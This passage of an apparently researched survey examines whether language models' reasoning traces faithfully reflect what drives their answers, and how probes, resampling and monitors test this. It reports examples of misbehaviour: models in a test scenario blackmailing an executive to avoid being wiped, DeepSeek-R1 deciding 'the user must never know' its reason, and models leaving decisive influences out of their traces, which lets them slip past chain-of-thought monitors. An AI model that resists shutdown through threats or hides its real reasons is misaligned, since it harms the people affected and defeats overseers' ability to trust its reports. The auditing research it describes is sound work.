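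Models cited most of the other details. In the loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues found 99 details that significantly affected the decisions of QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They discarded 96 of these because the model's reasoning cited them often enough. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base model but lacks that training, they discarded 104 of 107. The training made no visible difference to the share of details cited often enough, which was about 97% for both models.

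That is a much better record than in many hint experiments, but partly because of which details were included in the search. The candidates for the loan task included income and debt, which any lender would discuss. A detail also counted as "cited" if it was mentioned in the traces of more than 30% of the relevant responses, so a model could pass while leaving it out most of the time.

The traces usually mentioned details that had large effects. Living near the job raised interview offers by 20 percentage points, and the traces cited it in every decision that flipped. Models may write more about details that matter more, but the 30% threshold would produce a similar pattern by itself. When an effect is small, most flips are due to chance, so even a model that is open about its reasons will rarely cite the detail in 30% of them.

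Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about applicants' backgrounds far more than the other models. In the admissions task, it cited race in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. One trace described an applicant as a "likely underrepresented minority based on name" and counted this in her favor. Although GPT-4.1 seldom wrote about race, it admitted students 2.6 percentage points more often when the application suggested a minority background.

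Arcuschin and colleagues skipped any detail that a model already cited in more than 30% of its ordinary responses, so they never tested whether race changed Grok's admissions decisions. Their results therefore can't support their claim that the bias "operates identically in both models". Across all three tasks, the other six models had 30 unmentioned influences between them. Of these, 27 did not appear for Grok, 10 because Grok mentioned the detail and 17 because the effect was not significant.

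Reasoning that mentions the changed detail does not always explain the decision. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The study counts this as citing the background, so a model could favor some applicants because of their ethnicity, write that ethnicity is irrelevant, and still pass the check. An auditor should test whether such a denial is true.

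The method did fairly well in other checks. The model that looked for citations agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 traces, and it more often reported a citation that wasn't there than missed one that was. When the researchers gave a model 40 hidden preferences, the search found 34 and got the direction right for all 34. The search is less consistent for small effects. In five repeats of the loan search on Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender effect every time but an ethnicity effect only twice.

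### A remark made in passing

The wheelchair line is more like a passing remark than a planted answer or a field in a loan form. Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested such remarks on seven reasoning models in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. For example, a user choosing between two flights might mention that people have criticized one airline's labor practices. The researchers recorded which option a model normally chose, then added a remark that counted against it.

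The models switched in 31 to 53% of cases, depending on the model. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read each trace, knowing exactly which remark to look for, and judged whether it had played a role in the decision. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Effects that the monitor detected |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 16% of switches |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients or creative writing | 57% of significant shifts |
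| Choosing a software library and writing code | 93% of switches |

The same models can therefore appear more or less transparent depending on the task. Advice about whether to make a complaint seems closer to the everyday choices than to the coding task, but nobody has shown that the 16% figure applies to it. For the Claude models, the monitor could read only summarized traces, so summarizing may have removed some mentions of the remark. Summarizing can't explain the whole result, because detection was 40% or lower for every model on the everyday choices.

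The researchers tried to reduce the influence by telling models to concentrate on practical factors such as price and timing. Detection on the everyday choices fell to 5%, but the models switched almost as often as before. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped mentioning users' backgrounds but still gave narrow advice. A developer who checks only the traces could easily think that such an instruction had worked.

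Duzan and Stickland also tested whether an influence is easier to see when the model has to work it out. They replaced some remarks with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. The prompt might mention that one company operates the airline's flights, that another handles its baggage, and that the second company was fined for withholding overtime pay. The model had to combine these facts to connect the fine to the airline, and the chains were long enough that it could not do so without writing out its reasoning. Most models needed chains of six links for this, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15.

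For the everyday choices that could be rewritten this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%. It rose from 6% to 76% for Opus 4.5 but barely changed for Grok 3 Mini. The overall increase makes sense, because a model that must write down the links between the airline and the fine leaves evidence the monitor can find. But the monitor still missed about half the switches, and "I use a wheelchair" doesn't require working through such links, so a model can respond to it without writing anything about it.

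### What a missing mention leaves open

When changing a detail changes the answer but the trace doesn't mention that detail, the detail may have affected the answer through the reasoning steps or directly. The trace could read the same in both cases.

Zaman and Srivastava tried to separate these paths by mixing prompts and traces. They used traces that did not appear to mention the hint, and measured the probability p that the model gave the hinted answer:

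direct effect = p(hint, original trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

The "hinted trace" is the reasoning the model wrote when the prompt contained the hint. The researchers measured the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the steps the model had written without it. They measured the indirect effect by removing the hint but keeping the hinted trace.

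When the hint was a professor's opinion, it affected the answers of the three smaller models both directly and through the trace, and the two effects were often similar in size. A hint in the metadata mostly acted directly. When the hint was a set of black squares marking an answer, most of the effect came through the trace. So a hint can change an answer by changing the reasoning steps even if they never mention it, and a missing mention doesn't prove that the steps were irrelevant.

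These figures may be misleading for two reasons. Some traces state the chosen answer, and a trace that contains "the answer is B" will push the model towards B even if it had settled on B before writing any reasons. Also, the tool for detecting mentions of the hint found only 31% of the real ones in the researchers' own check, so some traces counted as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it.

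Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model that omits a hint once would mention it on another attempt. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 traces. A model would reach 89% in 16 independent attempts even if it mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces. Someone who sees a single trace therefore probably won't learn what influenced the model, though an auditor who can rerun the question may. For hints in metadata or black squares, extra attempts made little difference in the smaller models.

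*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found that changing how a report was framed flipped between half and four fifths of selected decisions, but models acknowledged the framing in only 20 to 68% of cases. They also emphasized other factors that had little effect on what they decided, so a factor that a model mentions may not have influenced its decision much.

Even if the answer stays the same, the model may have used the detail. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures influence by removing one piece of information and checking whether the answer changes. It notes that this test misses information that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway. For example, a model that would advise a quiet conversation with or without the wheelchair line may still have relied on that line when it was there.

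## Editing, replacing and resampling the reasoning text

Adding or removing the wheelchair line can show that the line affects the advice, but not whether the written reasoning contributed to that effect. To test this, researchers keep the question the same and cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or a new thought, or have the model rewrite it from a chosen sentence onward. If the advice stays the same through all of these changes, the written reasoning probably wasn't producing it.

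### Cutting a trace short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed early versions of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They prompted a model with 175 billion parameters to write out its reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged about four sentences. The researchers cut each trace after the first sentence, after the second and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time.

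The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. This fits the model's accuracy without a trace, which was 96% on the easiest science questions and only 28% on the algebra problems. A trace can also change answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, traces raised accuracy by one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the text more than in any other set except algebra.

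Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the trace. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model continued from the wrong number and chose a wrong answer. In two further tests, replacing the trace with dots gave no gain in accuracy, and rewording it made almost no difference. So the benefit of a trace came neither from extra computing time alone nor from a code hidden in its phrasing.

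On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did, probably because the largest model needed less help. These models are now old, and their traces are short, unlike the long native traces of current reasoning models. But the tests are still in use, and *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies all four to compare traces across languages. *Bypassing the Rationale* measures how much worse a model does when researchers alter its activations at the trace's tokens rather than elsewhere. Models tuned for reasoning tended to depend on the trace more than larger models without that tuning, but some plausible-looking traces had almost no influence.

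*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on "maximally serial" tasks, in which each step needs the result of the one before, accuracy depends entirely on what the trace contains. If someone replaces the trace with text chosen without regard to its content, accuracy falls to the level the model could reach without a trace, however it was trained. Workplace advice probably isn't such a task, because a model can write "talk to your manager first" without a long calculation. Only an experiment can therefore show whether the reasoning text affected the advice.

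An unchanged answer is also only limited evidence that the reasoning had no effect. The first sentence of the reasoning may have already determined the answer before the point where the text was cut, or the model may have reached the same answer in another way without the removed steps.

### Putting a thought into the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into native traces. They wrote 50 requests for lists for which one item appeared in nearly every answer, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The inserted sentence was an instruction to leave that item out, with either an extreme or a plausible reason. The extreme reason was hatred of humans. The plausible reason varied with the item, and for Einstein it was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

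Three open-weight models answered each request 100 times without an insertion and 100 times with each type of reason, which gave 45,000 answers. After each answer with an insertion, the researchers asked why the item was missing.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers that included the item** | | | |
| No insertion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Extreme reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
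| Plausible reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| **Explanations that gave the inserted reason** | | | |
| Extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The insertions lowered the item's share by 56 to 93 percentage points, so the text of a trace can change an answer. But the inserted sentence contained a decision about what to leave out as well as a reason. The experiment shows that models usually carry out a decision that someone has written into their trace, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary consideration, such as "the employee needs to feel heard", would have a similar effect.

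When asked about the omission, the models mostly gave other reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 recalled the hateful reason in its new trace and added that "the user must never know". The system prompt in that example described the model's thinking as private, which may have encouraged it to hide the reason.

The disclosure rates also seem to include answers that still named the item, which had no omission to explain. If so, DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% rate for plausible reasons could be as high as 63% among the answers that did leave the item out. For extreme reasons, the same correction only raises the rate from 5.1% to about 7%, so the counting doesn't explain why the models rarely report those reasons.

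In a case study, DeepSeek-R1 attributed the omission to the user when the instruction was in the user's message, but treated the omission as its own decision when the instruction was in its reasoning trace. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that reasoning models detected edits to their own traces with only very modest accuracy, and were about as good at detecting edits to other models' traces.

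### Why one trace is not enough

A reasoning trace that ended in "file a complaint" might have ended differently if the model had rewritten it from a sentence partway through. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that researchers should study the range of traces a model could write. They keep the text up to a chosen point, have the model write the rest many times, and count how often each outcome occurs.

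Suppose the third sentence of a trace is "the employee needs to feel heard". To measure its importance, the researchers would remove it and let the model continue from the second sentence 100 times. They would keep the continuations whose new third sentence means something different, and compare the advice with what the model gives when the original sentence stays:

importance(S) = KL( p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept) )

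DRIFTLENS also uses KL to compare shares of labels. If the model recommends a quiet conversation in 70% of runs with the sentence and 50% without it, the sentence's importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087.

This number can be too low, because the model may return to the same idea by writing "they will want someone to listen" two sentences later. The comparison is then between two traces that both contain the idea. Macar and colleagues therefore resample again from the place where the idea returns, and repeat this until it no longer appears. The number of rounds the idea survives is its resilience. They then recalculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

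They applied both measures to a scenario that Lynch and colleagues designed. In it, a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. For each of four open-weight models, the researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail and resampled 100 times from every sentence.

Sentences in these traces that give an obvious motive, such as "My primary goal is survival," mattered very little. They had the lowest resilience of any sentence type, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. In the two-way example above, which starts at 70%, a value that small would mean a shift of two to four points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat, had more influence.

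With the simpler measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. Differences appeared only when the researchers kept removed ideas from coming back, so a test that deletes a sentence once can easily rank the types wrongly.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about survival are closer to rationalizations than to causes of the decision. That seems right, but the threat of being wiped could still have influenced the models without any such sentence, because the emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout. The researchers acknowledge that a model's internal state may differ from what it writes, and they don't treat the result as definitive.

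### Sentences the model would not have written

Macar and colleagues also tested whether it matters where an inserted sentence comes from. They tried to discourage blackmail and whistleblowing by adding doubts, ethical concerns and similar thoughts to the traces. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model or from a different trace by the same model. For comparison, they had the model continue from the same point many times and picked continuations that happened to express the intended thought.

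The first three kinds of sentence had effects near zero on average. The model's own continuations had much larger effects, and eliminated blackmail for some types of thought. The model more often ignored a sentence that didn't fit. In the blackmail traces, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model's own sentences.

However, the plan changed immediately nearly as often with handwritten sentences (64.7%) as with the model's own (67.4%). So the handwritten doubts often diverted the reasoning briefly without changing where it ended up. The model's own sentences may also have worked better because they were more specific. "However, that's speculative" refers to the plan in the sentence before it, while "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere.

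A failed edit is therefore poor evidence that the text has no influence. If an auditor types "the employee has a strong legal case" into a trace about emotional support and the advice stays the same, the model may have ignored the sentence because it didn't fit the surrounding text. This pattern didn't hold on mathematics problems, where the model's own sentences had no visible local effect 32.3% of the time, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. A correction to a calculation probably depends less on the surrounding text.

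Hao and colleagues got large effects with sentences no model would have written, but those sentences were commands. Auditors who want to study the effect of ordinary reasons should use text that the model could have produced at that point, which requires access to its native trace. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because they couldn't access those models' thinking tokens.

### Moving a trace to another prompt

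Resampling can also show how a hint affects an answer when the trace never mentions the hint. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

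They then moved the trace to a prompt with the same question but no hint. They started with only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and had the model finish the reasoning and answer 100 times from each starting point. The hint could therefore affect the answer only through the sentences they had moved.

The more of the trace Macar and colleagues moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the bias accumulates. In the full set of traces, the word "Wait", which often comes before a change of mind, was 30% less frequent when the model had seen the hint.

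They contrast this with the idea that the model starts with the answer and constructs an argument for it. They reason that a model without the hint would have abandoned the argument if it were plainly bad. But a good rationalization would lead that model to the same answer too, and models tend to continue in the direction of whatever text they are given. Macar and colleagues accept that the reasoning is partly post hoc, because the hinted answer makes arguments in its favor more likely.

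The gradual rise may instead result from how the researchers selected traces. They chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, and any trace that ends in a particular answer will probably make that answer more likely as it goes on, with or without a hint. To separate the two explanations, they would need traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, note that their version of the test lacks this comparison. They used the same model and 40 traces that didn't mention a misleading sentence in the prompt. Half of those sentences made a false medical claim, and half only asserted a wrong answer. After a false claim, the wrong answer reached 50% at a median of 35% of the way through the trace. After a bare assertion, it reached 50% at 72% of the way through. A false claim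 may change how a model interprets the case from the beginning, whereas an assertion may only matter when the model has to choose. But models often commit to an answer late anyway, which could explain the 72% figure.

The wheelchair line doesn't recommend any advice, so it may act more like the medical claim and change the reasoning early. This is a guess based on 40 traces from one small model.

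### Small differences in hiring decisions

Macar and colleagues looked for the same kind of nudging in hiring decisions. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level computing job, changing the name on each résumé to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They picked eight résumés on which the model's decision varied from run to run. On average, it favored an interview 46.3% of the time. For each résumé and name, they collected 500 traces and had the model continue once from every sentence.

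One continuation says little about a single sentence, so they sorted each résumé's sentences into 32 groups with similar meanings. The effect of a group is the average change in the chance of an interview once the model has written a sentence from it:

effect = average of [ p(yes | text including the sentence) − p(yes | text before it) ]

In the model's reasoning about one résumé, the sentence "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance of an interview by 2.7 percentage points. "But the question is whether to interview" raised it by 4.9 points, perhaps because the bar is lower for an interview than for a job. In the reasoning about another résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance by 5.9 points.

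Sentences that raised the chance of an interview tended to appear more often when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a white man. The correlation was 0.25, which is unlikely to be due to chance but explains only about 6% of the variation. This fits a nudge, in which the name slightly changes how often the model writes each kind of sentence, even if no trace mentions race or gender.

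The researchers also estimated that the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, a result that was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. This figure is weaker evidence because it comes from a regression on which sentences appeared, not from resampling. A regression can attribute influence to sentences that only report a decision. Macar and colleagues give the example of traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no", which end in a rejection 99% of the time. Writing that sentence has almost no effect, since the earlier text has already determined the answer.

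### Testing a personal detail in the same way

Researchers could use the transplant to find out how the wheelchair line affects the model's advice to the employee. In an invented example, the model must answer yes or no to "Should I settle for a quiet word with my manager?" It says yes in 40% of runs without the line and 60% with it.

The researchers collect many traces from each version and cut them before they reach a conclusion. They place each trace after both prompts and have the model answer at once, without writing more steps. That gives four rates:

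| | Trace written without the line | Trace written with the line |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the line** | 40% | 55% |
| **Prompt with the line** | 45% | 60% |

Changing only the trace raises the rate from 40% to 55%, an indirect effect of 15 points, while changing only the prompt raises it to 45%, a direct effect of 5 points. Zaman and Srivastava measured the same two kinds of effect for hints. A developer who got the model to write the legal steps again could expect to undo most of the change.

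Now suppose the rate is 42% when only the trace changes and 58% when only the prompt changes. The total change is still 20 points, but 2 pass through the text and 18 bypass it. The two sets of traces might be the same as before, yet correcting their steps would hardly change the advice.

In real results, the two effects may not add up to the total change. If the rate were 60% in both mixed cases, the trace alone and the prompt alone would each be enough to produce the whole change, so dividing the 20 points between them would make no sense. The text can also change the rate in the opposite direction. Zaman and Srivastava found that when a hint was in the metadata, the reasoning Qwen-3-32B wrote with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely.

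The test also needs many runs. With 1,000 independent runs for each rate, a 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. With 200 runs, the margin is nearly 10 points, so the test could miss an effect that bypasses the reasoning text.

### Where to cut the trace

The cut matters because a trace that already contains "so a quiet word is best" will lead the model to that answer under either prompt. All 20 points would then seem to pass through the text, regardless of where the decision arose. Lanham and colleagues noticed the same problem in 2023 and reworded only the beginnings of traces, because the last steps almost always contained the answer.

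A model may already have settled on a choice even if its reasoning is cut just before the choice is announced. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately. Its preferred direction stopped changing a median of 49% of the way through the trace. In the 753 decisions where the trace announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled before the announcement, typically 523 tokens earlier.

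The model's preference switched six times on average before it settled, so the model hadn't simply decided at the start. When Okcu and colleagues moved the beginning of one trace to a different decision, the model's choice tended to follow the moved text. The text could therefore influence the choice, but each trace continued for a long stretch after the choice was stable. If researchers move that stretch as well, they may carry over a decision that the model has made but not yet stated.

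An early cut avoids this but leaves out steps that might have changed the advice. It is better to cut at several points and report how the effect grows, as Macar and colleagues did. Even an early step can reflect a leaning the model had before it began to write.

Moving a trace between prompts is also harder to interpret when the trace repeats a personal detail. A trace written for the prompt with the wheelchair line may say "since the user is in a wheelchair", so moving it to the other prompt puts the detail back in. The effect does pass through the text, but perhaps only because the text repeats the detail, and the steps about support might contribute nothing. Macar and colleagues avoided this by choosing traces that never mentioned the hint. Researchers studying personal details could analyze traces that mention the detail separately from those that don't.

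### When the stated reason is not the one that counts

Suppose the transplant works and 15 points do pass through the text. In the trace, the model argues that a formal complaint would be stressful and that the employee needs support. The advice might depend on that argument, but it might also depend on the gentle tone, or on the fact that the trace no longer mentions the emails.

The résumé results include an example of this gap. "So maybe he's overqualified" looks like a reason to reject someone, but in four of the eight résumés it was among the sentences that most raised the chance of an interview. The increase was small, about one point each time, but a reader would have expected a decrease.

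Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for this gap inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. They ran five small open-weight models on four sets of questions, once with a direct answer and once with a trace first, and recorded which concepts were active when the model gave its answer. Then they removed the concepts that both runs shared and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

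Δp = p(answer) − p(answer with the shared concepts removed)

A large drop means the answer depended on those concepts. Removing the same number of other active concepts, chosen at random, made almost no difference, so the drop wasn't just damage from tampering with the network.

The answer's dependence on the concepts the two runs share was only weakly linked to how many they shared. Cases with above-average overlap had a large drop about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, a relative increase the researchers report as only 8%. Even if an auditor could show that the same concepts were active with and without the trace, they would learn little about how much those concepts mattered.

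Wang and colleagues also compared the concepts with the written text. For a question about the decline of Chinese folk art, some of the shared concepts matched the trace's description of an art form in crisis. Another concerned translation from Chinese to English, which gives little reason to choose any of the answers. Across their examples, the trace omitted some concepts that had a large effect and included some content that wasn't among the most active concepts.

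This is evidence that a model's stated reasons can differ from the ones that affect its answer, but the study doesn't show how often they do. The comparison with the text relies on selected examples and automatically written descriptions of each concept. The researchers also kept only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a reasoning trace. This excludes every case where the reasoning changed the answer, and the employee's advice may be such a case.

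For a single piece of advice, researchers can test the stated reason more directly by changing the fact it relies on. If the model advises against a complaint and the reason in its trace is that complaining would be stressful, they can add that the employee has made complaints before and found them easy. If the model still recommends a quiet word just as often, stress probably wasn't the reason for its advice.

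## Looking for the decision inside the network

Transplanting a trace to another prompt can show how much of a personal detail's effect passes through the written steps, but not whether those steps came from a leaning the model had before it wrote anything. If the wheelchair line tips the model towards recommending a quiet conversation while it is still processing the prompt, its activations at the end of the prompt should already help to predict the advice. Researchers can check this with a probe, then use steering to test whether the information the probe reads affects the answer.

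### Reading the answer before the trace begins

To train such a probe, researchers have a model answer many questions with a reasoning trace. For each question, they record the final answer and the activations at the last token of the prompt. By then the model has processed the whole question but hasn't written any reasoning, so nothing the probe finds there can come from the trace.

Cox and colleagues, in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built a simple probe from averages:

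w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

Here μ(yes) is the average of the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and μ(no) is the average for those it went on to answer "no". Researchers call this the difference of means. It gives a direction, w, that points from "no" towards "yes". The score for a new question is the cosine of the angle between its activations, x, and that direction:

score = (x · w) / (‖x‖ × ‖w‖)

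Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If μ(yes) is (3, 1) and μ(no) is (1, 2), then w is (2, −1). A question with activations (4, 1) scores 0.76 and one with (1, 3) scores −0.14, so the model is more likely to answer "yes" to the first question.

The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Cox and colleagues tested five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, that developers had trained to follow instructions but not to reason before answering. They used 500 questions of each type to build a probe and another 500 to test it. The last column of the table averages the change in accuracy when the five models wrote a trace:

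| Question | AUC before the trace | Change in accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 | +1.2 points |
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 | +9.4 points |
| Does this statement fit the logic puzzle? | 0.69 to 0.88 | +9.7 points |

The logic puzzles gave clues about the order of three objects, and the model had to combine them. The probes did worst on these puzzles, probably because the models worked out much of the answer in the trace. But traces helped almost as much with the sports questions, where most of the probes scored above 0.9. So a trace can improve the answers even when a probe can predict them fairly well beforehand.

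The answers were also less fixed than the term "pre-committed" suggests. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But replacing it with a trace that argued for the opposite answer changed 52 to 78% of the models' answers about anachronisms, even though the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly.

### Steering towards the other answer

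To test whether w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations while the model wrote:

x′ = x + αw

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes towards "no". In the two-number example, adding w once turns (1, 3) into (3, 2) and raises the score from −0.14 to 0.50.

Steering often flipped answers the model had originally got right. For comparison, the researchers pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. Strong random pushes flipped up to about half the answers, as expected if they left the model guessing between "yes" and "no". Pushing along w flipped more answers than that, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models.

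Some steered traces contained invented facts that supported the new answer. In a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, the steered model wrote that he was a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. In other traces, the model stated the facts correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion. In one, it wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged the statement that they were the cheapest implausible.

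Incoherent reasoning was more common than neat rationalizations like the one about Messi. Another model classified a random sample of 200 traces with flipped answers. In 47, false premises led logically to the answer. In 40, the premises were true but the answer didn't follow, and in 108, the premises were false and the answer didn't follow. This last kind became more common as the researchers pushed harder.

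The researchers kept steering the model until it had finished its answer, so they may have directly biased its choice of final word. This would explain the trace about limes, where only the conclusion was wrong. They acknowledge the problem and suggest that future experiments stop steering before the answer. The false premises show that steering also affected the reasoning, but they don't show that a leaning at the end of the prompt normally does.

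Cox and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. The AUC was considerably lower than for the other models, except on anachronisms. Steering flipped barely more answers than random pushes did. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out most of their answers in the trace. However, steering also failed on anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. Perhaps the model relies on its trace even when it has an early leaning, or perhaps this kind of steering doesn't work well on it. Another team left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering tests because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components for each token.

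### Deciding whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) steered two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, in *Therefore I am. I Think*. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. On both benchmarks, probes could predict this decision before the first reasoning token, with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.95 in three.

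The AUC dropped at a point about 5% of the way through the trace, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. Predictions made before the trace matched those made at its end more than 80% of the time. That is a strong early leaning, but some decisions may still change during the reasoning.

The researchers computed a difference of means from activations before the trace and used it to push models towards or away from a tool call. These are the shares of decisions that flipped at the highest strength:

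| Model and benchmark | Pushed away from a tool call | Pushed towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the decisions, so the effect wasn't just damage from a strong push.

The push flipped 26 to 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model wrote a reasoning trace, compared with 18 to 29% when it answered without one. The researchers added the push at every token, so a longer response gave the push more chances to take effect, and each altered sentence became input for the next.

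In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it noted the same mismatch, then decided that the right response was to set the volume to 100.

Two other models compared the steered traces with the originals. Their classifications matched in 161 cases where steering had produced a tool call. In 108 of these, the trace contained invented facts, user intentions or settings, and in 48 it dismissed an obstacle it had just mentioned. But of the 88 cases where steering had prevented a tool call, only four traces relied mainly on invented support. Most of the others showed longer hesitation, wavering, or a smooth argument for the new decision. The task may explain some of this difference, because a tool call often needs details that the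 user hasn't given, while declining to make one doesn't.

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models during both the prompt and the response. Their results show that the direction can change decisions, but not that the decision normally forms before the trace. Steering at every token could work just as well on a decision that usually forms halfway through the trace.

### Easy questions and hard questions

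The point at which a model decides seems to depend on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recalling facts, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science problems that take several steps.

Researchers tried three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished reasoning trace. They used a probe, made the model answer immediately, and had another model read the text and say whether the trace had indicated an answer yet. On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before a reader of the text could tell which answer was coming. On the hard questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

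The researchers measured this difference by comparing how fast the probe and the text reader gained accuracy over the trace. A value near 0 means both improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS 120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

In 215 of 522 traces on the easier questions, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. On one question, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly moved. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe predicted the Python 2 answer until the model noticed that the question was about Python 3. The text and the probe's prediction then changed at about the same time.

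Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning about "New World Order" performative because the text doesn't show how confident the model already is. That term may be too harsh, since going through the other options is a sensible way to check an answer that is probably right. But the criticism is still valid for an auditor, because the options the model discussed at length had little to do with how it chose.

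Phrases that signal a change of mind, such as "wait", appeared about half as often per step in the steadily confident traces as in the others. But the researchers found no consistent pattern in whether these phrases came before or after a shift in the probe's prediction. The phrases therefore suggest that the model was unsure about the question, but they don't show when its answer changed.

The researchers needed a probe that combined information from the whole trace so far, because ordinary probes that read a single token did little better than chance. This might also explain why the AUC dropped early in the trace in the tool experiments, where the probes read one token at a time. The drop may mean that the information was stored at other tokens, not that the models had become less certain.

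It isn't clear where workplace advice falls between these extremes. The closest task in these studies is judging whether an action is socially acceptable. On that task, a probe could predict the answer almost perfectly, and writing a trace didn't improve accuracy. But the questions described actions in a few words, such as "keeping things clean". An employee's dispute with a manager involves evidence, policy and risk, which the model may have to combine before it can recommend anything.

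### What a probe may be reading instead

A probe can predict an answer without detecting a decision. Suppose a model usually recommends filing a complaint when the employee has emails that prove authorship. The activations at the end of the prompt will encode that the question mentioned emails. A probe could use this to predict the advice well, even if the model doesn't decide what to recommend until it writes the trace.

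Researchers can check for this with a text-only baseline, a classifier that predicts the answer from the words of the prompt alone. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence of an early decision.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, made this comparison. Their model, Qwen3-8B, read part of a group conversation and decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent:

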